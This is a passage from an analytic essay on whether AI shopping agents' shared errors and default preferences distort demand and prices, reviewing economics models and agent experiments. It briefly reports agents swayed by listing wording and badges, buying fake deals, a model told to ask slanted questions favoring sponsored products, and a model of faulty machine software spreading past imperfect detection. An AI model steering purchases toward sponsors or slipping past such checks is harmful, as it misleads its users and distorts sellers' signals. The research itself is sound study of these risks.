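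Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, show that distorted choices can even benefit buyers. They model persuasive advertising, but the mathematics also applies to an agent that overvalues a product on its user's behalf. A monopolist sells a good that people value at anywhere from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and it must charge everyone the same price. At a price of p it sells to a fraction 1 − p of people, so with no production costs it earns the most by charging 0.5. A "designer" can then raise anyone's valuation, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. The prices below are Dai and Koh's, and the other columns mostly follow from their set-up:

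| How valuations change | Price | People who buy | Consumer surplus at original valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Same increase for everyone, best for the seller | 0.57 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Targeted increases, best for the seller | 0.82 | 82% | −0.19 |
| Targeted increases, best for consumers | 0.27 | 94% | 0.25 |

In the last row, the designer raises every valuation between 0.06 and 0.27 to exactly 0.27. The monopolist can now sell to 94 per cent of people at 0.27, which earns about as much as selling to half of them at 0.5, and it chooses the lower price. About a fifth of people pay more than the good is worth to them, but everyone who valued it above 0.27 gets it for less than it is worth to them. Total consumer surplus doubles before we subtract the cost of the persuasion.

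Hadfield and Koh take this as a sign that agents' distortions could make consumers better off overall. That seems right in principle, but only if the seller has market power and the designer knows everyone's valuation and works for the buyers. A designer working for the seller would use the same ability to distort valuations to raise the price to 0.82, at which consumers as a group would be better off without the product. Dai and Koh also find that a designer who cares only about consumers' welfare, judged by their original valuations, can achieve no more by manipulating consumers than by choosing what information to give them.

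The low price is also a poor signal. The last person to buy at 0.27 originally valued the good at only 0.06, so a producer who judged that person's wants by the price would overestimate them by a factor of more than four.

### What the first welfare theorem needs

According to the first welfare theorem, the standard formal argument for trusting markets, no feasible change to a competitive market's outcome could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off, under certain conditions. Suppose such a change existed and it benefited Meg. Her new basket must cost more than her old one at market prices, because otherwise she would have bought it already. For a similar reason, nobody else's basket can cost less than before. The new baskets would then be worth more in total than anything the economy can produce at those prices, so the change can't be feasible.

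The argument depends on Meg buying the best basket she can afford. If an agent shops for her, it might choose a worse basket than she could have afforded. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restores the proof by assuming either that the agent's objective matches its user's welfare or that some priced correction leads it to choose as if it did. If neither is true, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the outcome might still be efficient by luck. The paper also assumes that buyers take prices as given and can verify what they are buying, and that nobody can manipulate their preferences without compensation or regulation.

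These conditions are much stricter than Hadfield and Koh's because they protect each user, not just the price. If a million agents make independent errors, the price stays at $30, but most users get the wrong amount. This violates Perrier's condition unless something corrects the errors.

Perrier also derives a limit on how much a user can lose at given prices. If the agent never misjudges the value of an affordable basket by more than $5, its user loses at most $10. In the worst case, it overvalues the basket it picks by $5 and undervalues the best one by $5. An agent that overvalues every basket by the same $5 does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The limit only makes sense if we can measure the agent's objective and the user's welfare on the same scale, which is hard to do for a real person.

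### Errors that reproduce

In all these examples, an error affects one purchase and then disappears. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens if errors can spread. Their model is about production, and consumers play little part in it. Firms run machines on a limited supply of electricity, and the software in each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine gets a copy of the software in the machine that made it. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods, while a faulty machine makes slightly more than one replacement.

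If buyers can identify each machine's software perfectly, faulty machines can have a price of zero. Firms then have no reason to give them the electricity they need to multiply, and the efficient outcome is stable. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and gradually take over. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, although the economy uses all its electricity to make machines.

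Ely and Szentes prove that the same thing happens even if buyers can identify faulty machines almost perfectly. Suppose that buyers measure how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and that larger errors are steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.005 copies will give a reading too high to come from an efficient machine about once in 800 times. Even if firms destroy all its copies whenever this happens, it leaves 1.0037 copies on average, so the fault spreads. Halving the fault halves its advantage but quarters the chance of detection. A small enough fault will therefore spread however accurate the measurements are.

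This result depends on the largest measurement errors being very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, which Ely and Szentes's assumptions rule out, buyers would detect the same machine one time in 40. It would then leave only 0.98 copies on average, so it would die out.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised other objections to an earlier draft. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so machines can keep multiplying without each new one becoming more expensive to make. It also gives people little they can do about a faulty machine except destroy it, although a better contract might give the machine an incentive to behave. The model fits shopping agents even less well, because an agent that buys too much gum doesn't create more agents that do the same. Agents could multiply in a similar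 way if they favored products whose sales paid for more copies of the same agent, but that would need a separate model.

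## How similar are the mistakes AI models make?

On quiz questions, the errors of two copies of the same AI model have a correlation of about 0.7, and those of models from different developers about 0.4. If shopping errors were that similar, adding more buyers would do little to cancel them out. But a quiz question has the same right answer for everybody, while most purchases depend on taste. Experiments in mock shops are closer to real shopping, but they haven't measured how correlated the errors are.

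### Copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which ten AI agents bet on quiz answers. Each question came from a test of common misconceptions and offered one correct and one incorrect answer. The agents were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each agent began with $100 and received the current price before it bet. Agents that had been right before had more money to bet with.

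The market of ten copies got 67.6 per cent of the questions right and a single copy got 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. If ten forecasters were each right 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, a simple majority of them would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 20 or 40 copies did no better.

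We can see why with a made-up model. Suppose that out of 100 questions it always gets 55 right, always gets 15 wrong, and answers the other 30 at random. It is right 70 per cent of the time. If q is its chance of getting a particular question wrong, and q̄ is the average of q over all questions, the error correlation between two copies is:

ρ = variance of q / [q̄(1 − q̄)] = (0.225 − 0.09) / 0.21 ≈ 0.64

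A market of these copies gets the 55 right and the 15 wrong, however many copies take part. On the other 30, the bets split about evenly, so the market is right about half the time. It therefore scores about 70 per cent, the same as a single copy.

Begin and colleagues also tested three other families of small models. The correlation between copies averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between models from different families it was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In Forter's data for late November, two agent orders picked at random had a 35 per cent chance of coming from the same agent. If the correlation is 0.68 for pairs from the same agent and 0.40 for all others, the average is 0.50, and the effective number of independent buyers is 2 even if millions of people delegate their purchases.

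### Why copies agree

Developers often finish a model with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this step. They also tried several ways to make the copies differ, including raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. In the table, accuracy is for single agents in the first four rows and for ten-agent markets in the next two.

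| What changed | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64% → 67% |
| Preference training, Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 68% → 78% |
| Temperature raised from 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.85 → 0.54 | 71% → 69% |
| Temperature raised from 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.85 → 0.21 | 71% → 62% |
| Copies at different temperatures | 0.60 → 0.45 | 70% → 66% |
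| Copies with different roles, such as skeptic | 0.60 → 0.44 | 70% → 73% |
| Llama mixed with Qwen | 0.68 → 0.40 | not reported |

In another pair of models, preference training raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version without that training was right only 54 per cent of the time. A model that mostly guesses makes nearly independent errors, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

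These comparisons support a narrower claim than the study's title, which attributes monoculture to preference training. They measure how often copies of one model agree, and the copies differ only by chance. Training that makes a model's answers less random therefore raises the correlation, even if it makes the model no more like its competitors. In the made-up example, it might turn the 30 random answers into 20 that are always right and 10 that are always wrong, which would raise accuracy to 75 per cent and the correlation to 1.

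A lower correlation isn't always better either. At a temperature of 1.5, a greater number of individual mistakes mostly replaced the shared ones. Giving the copies different roles looks more promising, although the gain in accuracy is within the margin of error.

These models are all small by current standards, and a test built around common misconceptions may make their errors look more alike than they usually are.

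### Models from different developers

Larger and better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions, and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if the models had chosen their wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

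More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. In the study's regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both miss. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, having the same developer adds 7 and having the same basic architecture adds 8. Helm is probably the better guide to shopping agents, because it includes commercial families such as GPT and Claude.

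Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the exams' answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's measured errors as it improves.

Brand names can conceal how closely two models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The concentration index for agent orders would count two shopping agents related in this way as separate competitors. Models can also become alike through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared how 18 models from 8 providers used software tools, counting only the steps that a task didn't require.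 Models from the same family were 5.9 points more alike than models from different families.

The test most like shopping is about hiring, since matching people to jobs is a bit like matching products to people. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and subtracted human ratings to get each model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because a mistake in the human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction. If the models' errors were independent and the human rater's errors were as large as each model's, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

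The study also simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model picked at random, the figure was about 20 per cent. Some of those applicants must have been unsuited to the job, so we can't attribute the whole difference to error. But twenty different shopping agents could similarly all leave the same product off their shortlists.

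Shared errors also make a second model a weak check on the first. When a model judged other models' exam answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Similar compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that figures like these depend heavily on the baseline. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study.) The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and there are two possible answers, they should agree on this share of questions:

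p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two copies of the made-up model above, this baseline is 58 per cent. They actually agree on 85 per cent, because they agree on the 55 questions they always get right, the 15 they always get wrong and half of the remaining 30. The excess agreement is therefore 27 percentage points. Now suppose the baseline also accounts for each question's difficulty, treating 55 questions as easy, 15 as very hard and 30 as in between. It then predicts 85 per cent agreement, so the excess disappears even though the models are the same.

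Jo and colleagues analyzed the data from Helm and Hugging Face using a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option. Most of the excess correlations then shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

This could mean that Helm's models are nearly independent, or that they are all so similar that the method can't detect it. The researchers couldn't tell which, because the estimated difficulty of a question depends on which models take the test. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, there seemed to be hardly any excess correlation, because a question that all of them got wrong simply counted as hard. When they added models from other developers, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same thing happened with a set of simple statistical models that predicted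 people's incomes. The researchers also proved that for any pattern of agreement, however strong, some baseline makes the models look independent.

For prices, though, the raw correlation is the relevant one, because a shared mistake distorts demand whether we call it monoculture or difficulty. If every model overrates the same monitor, the method would treat that monitor as a hard case and remove it from the measured correlation. The agents would still all buy it, and its maker would still see demand that doesn't reflect what people want.

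To judge whether delegation makes matters worse, we need a comparison with human shoppers. If people find the same comparisons hard and make the same mistakes, handing the choice to a model changes little. There is little evidence on how similar human shoppers' mistakes are. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. That suggests models are less varied than people, but creative tasks are not much like choosing a product.

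### Models in a mock shop

Researchers at Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI built ACES, the simulated online shop used in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. An agent has to choose one of eight listings in a category, each with a title, price, rating, number of reviews and sometimes a tag. One set of toothpastes included a sponsored Boka at $35.97 with a rating of 4.5, and a Colgate at $12.96 with a rating of 4.7 and the platform's "overall pick" tag. The researchers shuffled the listings, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added tags at random. They then used the logit model from the previous section to estimate how much each of these changes affected a product's chance of being chosen.

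In ACES, a product's market share is the fraction of trials in which the model chose it, with the products' order varied between trials. An even split would give each of the eight products 12.5 per cent, but the agents often concentrated on a few products and never chose some of the others. The products chosen most often also differed between models, so a shop's sales would depend on which model its customers used.

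Newer agents do better at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, such as finding the cheapest of several otherwise identical products. But the broader pattern persisted when the researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all new in late 2025.

Some of the agents' biases differed between models, while others went the same way:

| Feature of the listing | Effect on the agents' choices |
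|---|---|
| Position on the page | Strong, but different models favored different positions |
| Sponsored tag | Lowered a product's chances |
| Platform's endorsement | Raised a product's chances |
| Lower price, higher rating, more reviews | Raised a product's chances, by very different amounts |

If shoppers use several models, the position effects partly offset one another, but the endorsement effects add up, because a platform's badge on one toothpaste increases that toothpaste's sales through every model. Favoring a badged product isn't necessarily a mistake, since a badge may be a good guide to quality in a real shop, although the researchers assigned badges at random in the experiment.

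A model's preference for certain listing positions can also become a bias toward a particular product. ACES shuffled the listings, so no product kept a favored position for long. If a real shop lists products in the same order for every agent, the product in the favored position gains sales across all users of that model.

Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, but were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list. A product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to low reasoning effort. So two people who use the same model with different reasoning settings may get different errors, and a developer who reduces reasoning to cut costs could increase the shared bias for everyone.

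Updates can have sudden effects too. In ACES, replacing one version of a model with the next sometimes reshuffled market shares drastically. A toothpaste maker could lose much of its demand overnight, even though no customer had changed their mind. Small changes to a listing's wording mattered as well. Rewriting a product's description to suit the agents could significantly raise its market share. (A later section looks at how sellers might exploit this.)

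### Errors that all go one way

Five models made the same kind of mistake in *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026). Each had to choose a product under a rule that allowed only one correct answer. Adding product reviews about features irrelevant to the rule made every model more likely to choose an inferior product and more than doubled the average probability of doing so. The increase was 13.5 percentage points for products that failed a hard requirement and 8.1 points for products that qualified but cost more.

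Even critical reviews of the inferior product made all five models more likely to choose it. Changing which product the reviews discussed shifted the probability by 16.9 points, while changing criticism to praise shifted it by only 2.2. If this happens in real shops, products that people write about a lot will gain sales through every model, and switching models won't do much to prevent this.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which the models differed more. Nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus never did. If each model made equally many trips, the other eight bought it about 42 per cent of the time on average. No model can make the opposite mistake, so Opus lowers the average error only by sparing its own users and doesn't offset the other models' errors.

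How people use agents can also push errors in one direction. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, with eight models. The agents were less likely to find the lowest price per unit when their instructions were vague and inspecting a product carried an artificial cost. Real agents face a similar constraint, because every page they open takes time and computing power. If many people give short instructions to agents that open few pages, packages that look cheap but contain little could sell too well.

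Agreement between agents is easier to observe than error, but harder to interpret. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, found that when one shopping agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73 per cent of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). Any two agents may agree much less often than that. With five agents, for example, a pairwise agreement rate of about 28 per cent would produce the same figure if the matches were independent. The agents may also have agreed because the product was good. The overlap was greatest for broad requests, and more specific needs changed some choices, which suggests that the agents weren't recommending the same products regardless of what people asked for.

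### Erratic and biased at once

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that repeating a request changed the recommended products, which may cast doubt on whether a chatbot's mistakes are systematic. But differences between the systems persisted. When ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same question, they had only 5.4 per cent of their displayed websites in common, and in about three quarters of comparisons they had none.

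A model can vary from one query to the next and still favor the same product across millions of purchases. Suppose half of all buyers would choose headphones A and the other half headphones B, at the same price. A model can't tell these buyers apart, and each time it has a 60 per cent chance of picking A. Two people who make the same request get different headphones 48 per cent of the time. A reviewer who made ten test purchases would have trouble noticing the bias, because the model would pick A more often than B in only 63 per cent of such tests. But if a million people use the model, it buys about 600,000 pairs of A, give or take 500, when only 500,000 people would have chosen them.

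The error correlation can be low in a case like this. Imagine many markets like the one for headphones, with the model favoring A in half of them and B in the other half. Count an error as +1 if the agent buys A for somebody who wants B, −1 if it buys B for somebody who wants A, and 0 if it chooses correctly. Across all the markets, these errors average zero and have a variance of 0.5. The covariance between the errors for two buyers in the same market is 0.1², or 0.01, so the correlation is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The errors for any two buyers are therefore almost unrelated, even though every market has 100,000 too many sales of one product and 100,000 too few of the other.

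Now suppose the model drops all randomness and buys the same headphones for everybody in a market. The covariance rises to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.5. The correlation doesn't reach 1 because half of the users want what the model buys. On a quiz, a model that always gives the same answers has a correlation of 1 with its copies, because each answer is wrong for everybody or for nobody. So a correlation of 0.7 on quiz questions may not be 0.7 for purchases. It would probably be lower where tastes differ, but the headphone example shows that even a much lower correlation can go with a large mistake in sales.

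### The missing measurement

No one has yet estimated the error correlation for current agents buying for real people. Researchers would need to know, for many people in the same market, what the agent bought and what the user would have chosen if well informed. The exam studies don't provide this because their questions have correct answers that don't depend on taste. In the original ACES experiments, the agents had no information about individual users, so the results show which products the models favored but not how far those products were from what users wanted. The agents also saw only one page of results and didn't read reviews.

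Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that real shoppers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This rate can overstate how often the assistants make mistakes, because someone who gets five good suggestions and buys one has rejected four. It also doesn't show whether the assistants made the same bad suggestions to everybody.

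Testing the right system is also difficult. Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection meant for software. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* warns that these results don't necessarily apply to the apps consumers use, which may have different search tools and remember a user's earlier conversations.

With 50 people in each of 100 markets like the one for headphones, the study could detect a correlation of 0.02 from 5,000 purchases. Finding out what those people would have chosen if well informed would be much harder than collecting the purchases.

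## Can one shared model still act on each buyer's own wants?

One model can buy different things for different people. If you ask for headphones that fit under a cycle helmet and your neighbor asks for a pair that works in the rain, the same model can find a suitable pair for each of you. This weakens some of the evidence in the previous section. For example, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* instructed the agent to choose for "a typical person", which may be partly why sales were so concentrated.

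### Stated, inferred and default preferences

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of people who do paid tasks online. One participant wrote that they liked games and puzzles and never took tasks that required recording audio. These are *stated preferences*. A language model can reasonably guess that this person would also dislike recording video. That is an *inferred preference*, which the agent works out from a user's words or past choices. The participant wrote nothing about typing long answers, for example, so if that matters to the choice, the agent has to use a *default preference*, which it would apply to anyone who gave it no reason to do otherwise.

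Shared bias comes mainly from defaults, because a wrong default is the same for everyone who leaves that preference unstated. When an agent misreads someone's words or history, the mistake depends partly on that person, so it will often differ from one user to the next.

Suppose that headphones A and B cost the same but differ in fit, sound, weight, controls and looks. Half of all buyers prefer A's version of each feature, independently of their other preferences, and each buyer wants the pair they prefer on more features. Half of the buyers therefore want A. They tell their agents only about fit and sound. If the shared model defaults to a preference for A's weight, controls and looks, A wins on at least three of the five features for every buyer, so the agents buy A for everyone, including those who asked for B's fit and sound.

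The agent does better if it can infer some of the other preferences from past purchases. The last column shows an agent without defaults, which ignores the features it knows nothing about and tosses a coin if the rest are tied:

| What the agent knows | A's share of sales, if defaults favor A | Buyers who get the wrong pair, if defaults favor A | Buyers who get the wrong pair, without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
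| 2 stated preferences | 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 stated, 1 inferred | 88% | 38% | 19% |
| 2 stated, 2 inferred | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| All 5 preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, both agents choose wrongly for 19 per cent of buyers. Without defaults, some mistakes favor A and others hurt it, so A still gets its correct half of the sales, whereas with defaults all the mistakes favor A.

A default can also be a good guess. If most people really did prefer A's looks, assuming so would help more users than it hurt. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model an AI whose defaults match the population's average taste. Users choose how much effort to put into explaining what they want, and the result is a weighted average:

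result = w × (what the user conveys) + (1 − w) × default

The weight w rises with the user's effort. People with nearly average tastes accept the default, and people with more unusual tastes explain more, up to the point where they would rather do the job themselves. The people who end up furthest from what they wanted are those whose tastes are just close enough to average that they don't bother explaining. In Castro and colleagues' illustrative case, about 61 per cent of users would say nothing about their tastes, though this figure depends on the assumed effort of explaining.

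The formula also shows how far a bad default can move a price. If the default is 10 units too high and w is 0.6, each user gets 4 units too many. In the earlier market with linear supply and demand, full delegation would then raise the price by $1.33. Users can reduce the error by explaining more, but in this model no finite amount of explanation eliminates it. Even if the default matches users' average want, purchases vary less than wants do, which alone raised the price of course books from $8 to $9.75 in the earlier example.

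### How much do people tell an agent?

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how much an AI agent gains from knowing its user. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an agent, and then make 13 similar choices. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the second set of choices.

| What the agent had | Choices it predicted correctly |
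|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The best agent beat a coin toss, which would be right 50 per cent of the time, by 24 points, and 15 of those points came from what it would have assumed about anybody. Not all the remaining errors are due to the agent, because a standard economic model fitted to each person's earlier choices did only about as well, at 75 per cent. Lotteries are also unusual in having average payouts that an agent can calculate, so assuming the same thing about everyone may work better for lotteries than for shoes.

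People apparently left useful things out of their instructions, which averaged 239 characters. When Claude wrote instructions from each person's earlier choices, they averaged 1,546 characters and accuracy rose to 73 per cent. On average, two well-selected earlier choices were as informative as a person's own instructions. People also couldn't tell which agent suited them better. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56 per cent picked it, not significantly more than chance.

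This favors learning from what people do. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) similarly found that, in judging whether an agent should buy without asking first, a few of the person's own decisions on that question were a better guide than any prompt or choice of model the researchers tried.

Writing much longer instructions is a less promising remedy. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models followed instructions less well when a single prompt listed every requirement. The models could often guess requirements the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and updates were more likely to worsen performance on these unstated requirements than on stated ones.

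A model also has a default for handling conflicting evidence about a user. When a person's instructions and earlier choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent.

### Which question the agent asks

An agent can rely less on defaults if it asks questions, but answering them takes effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) treats this as a trade-off for users between describing their preferences in more detail and looking through more recommendations.

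Which question the agent asks matters too, because it determines which preferences the agent still has to assume. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a third feature. If the agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a buyer may truthfully answer "comfort" and get the comfortable pair, even if the third feature matters three times as much to them.

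In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested such questions in 40 simulated cases. One model asked a question, a simulated buyer answered honestly, and a second model recommended one of two products without knowing which was sponsored. After a neutral question, the second model recommended the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time. When Li instructed the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70 per cent. Telling the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale did not change the share.

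The buyers and their preferences were invented, and the model asked harmful questions because it was explicitly told to, so this isn't evidence that shopping agents ask such questions. It does show that honest answers don't guarantee independent errors across buyers. If one model asks a million people about comfort and battery life, it fills in the third preference, which it didn't ask about, for all of them.

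### When a preference becomes a rule

People who state a preference seldom add how much they would give up for it, so the agent has to supply the strength. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, studied this with ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In more than 80,000 trials, agents running on 17 models compared two similar products and put one in the cart. The researchers varied the order of the products and added persuasive lines, such as a claim that one was a best seller. They also had 30 people choose between the same products. The table gives the change in a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

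| Feature of the product | People | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | +5 | +3 to +81 |
| Lower price | +9 | −1 to +34 |
| Persuasive line | +10 | −4 to +37 |
| Seen first | +4 | −35 to +89 |

The study included so few people that only the persuasive line had a statistically significant effect on them. Even so, most models responded to ratings far more strongly than people did.

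In those trials, the agents had no information about the user. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a short profile, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents responded strongly to whatever preference the profile mentioned and largely disregarded everything else. Cherep and colleagues say such preferences acted "almost like hard rules".

So one model can make different choices for different people, but it can also treat people who use the same words as if they want the same thing. Suppose 100 people say they are on a tight budget, and the most extra they would pay for a better kettle is spread evenly from nothing to $20. If the better kettle costs $5 more, 75 of them would want it. An agent that takes "tight budget" to mean "buy the cheapest" would buy it for none of them. The maker would conclude that these customers don't value quality, although most would have paid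 for it.

Profiles may also work less well for people with unusual tastes. Reusens and colleagues expect agents' demand to be more uniform than people's, but they list user profiles as one thing that could make it more varied. They cite a simulation in which models given different occupations and incomes spent money much as a varied population would. But they also cite evidence that models have more trouble following uncommon preferences. If so, profiles will help least for people whose tastes are furthest from the model's defaults.

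### Agents can differ when wants don't

The best evidence that a shared model needn't produce uniform results comes from an experiment on negotiating the price of a used Toyota. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate for them as buyer and as seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere, the buyer could get the same kind of car elsewhere for $22,000, and participants earned more the better their agents did. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The text of the instructions explained 63 per cent of the variation, and using better models made little difference.

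However, everyone in this experiment had the same goal, so the variation didn't reflect different wants. Some people were better at writing instructions, a skill that Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". A low price for the Toyota could mean that the seller had written poor instructions. Such errors are still better for prices than a shared default, because they come from individual users and are more likely to cancel out.

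In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded their actual belongings without consulting them again, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste very closely, but a second snowboard was worth much less to him than the first.

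The prices that employees asked for did affect the outcome. Sellers who told their agents to haggle aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had also named higher asking prices. The instruction to haggle had no significant effect of its own.

The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran parallel markets in which some people had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The $27 difference didn't reflect what either person wanted. On average, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and they rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did.

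Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its results and those of Imas and colleagues. The results on instructions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Anthropic tested only aggressiveness while Imas and colleagues analyzed the whole text. It is harder to explain why the model mattered in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. Perhaps people who write out a full strategy, as the Toyota negotiators did, leave the model less to fill in.

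### The case for a better signal

People who shop for themselves also miss products that would suit them. They look at a few products, buy a familiar brand, and sign phone contracts that don't fit how they use their phones. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could do better because they make searching and expressing preferences much easier. An agent might notice that a home buyer keeps choosing houses near parks without ever mentioning them. If agents consistently steered people to products that suited them, producers would get "clearer market signals about consumer preferences" and have less reason to spend money on persuasion.

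Shahidi and colleagues also expect sophisticated agents to resist advertising that contains no useful information. ABxLab gives this only mixed support. Persuasive lines affected eight of the 17 models more than they affected people, and the other nine less than they affected people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The argument about search is stronger, although one theoretical result seems to count against it. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares visiting a few candidates yourself, such as potential partners or homes, with having an AI search an unlimited number while making a small random error about each attribute. Liang proves that with enough attributes, visiting two candidates gives a better expected result than the unlimited search. Almost all candidates are then about equally far from your ideal, so the AI's errors mostly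 determine which one looks best to it.

But "enough" can be a very large number. In Liang's model, every candidate is within a distance of 1 from the ideal. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each attribute, the formulas give these results:

| Attributes that matter | Visits needed to beat an unlimited AI search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 264 |
| 200 | 2 |

Adding attributes makes the AI more useful at first, because good matches become rarer and a wide search is more valuable. The AI eventually fails because the mathematical model keeps every candidate within a distance of 1, so candidates differ less on each attribute as more are added, while the AI's error stays at 0.1. By 200 attributes, the error is larger than the typical difference the AI is trying to measure. Most things people buy online are probably more like the case with five attributes, so the benefit of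 a wide search should often outweigh small random errors.

Some of the errors may not be random, though. In an extension of the model, the AI has more data about some candidates than others. The two groups are equally common and equally suitable, but the AI chooses the well-documented candidates more than half the time, and almost always when there are enough attributes. If shopping agents do the same, products with detailed listings will gain sales from every user.

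Shahidi and colleagues could therefore be right that agents serve people better and still be wrong about the signal. Suppose that people choosing between headphones A and B for themselves get the wrong pair 30 per cent of the time, and that the mistakes favor A and B equally. They switch to the agent that knows four of their five preferences and has a default favoring A. Now only 19 per cent get the wrong pair, so delegating makes sense for the average buyer. But B's share of sales falls from 50 to 31 per cent, and its maker loses more than a third of its customers although just as many people want B as before.

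## Would sellers and attentive buyers correct the error?

The maker of headphones B lost more than a third of its customers to an agent's default and wants the mistake corrected. In a financial market, anyone who noticed a mistake that large could try to profit by trading against it. Nobody can make that trade in a retail market, so any correction has to come from customers and competitors, who usually have less to gain than a trader would.

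### Why nobody can bet against a toaster

A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it at today's price and later buying one back to return to its owner. If the trader is right, buying it back costs less than the sale brought in, and the sale also pushes the price down toward the right level.

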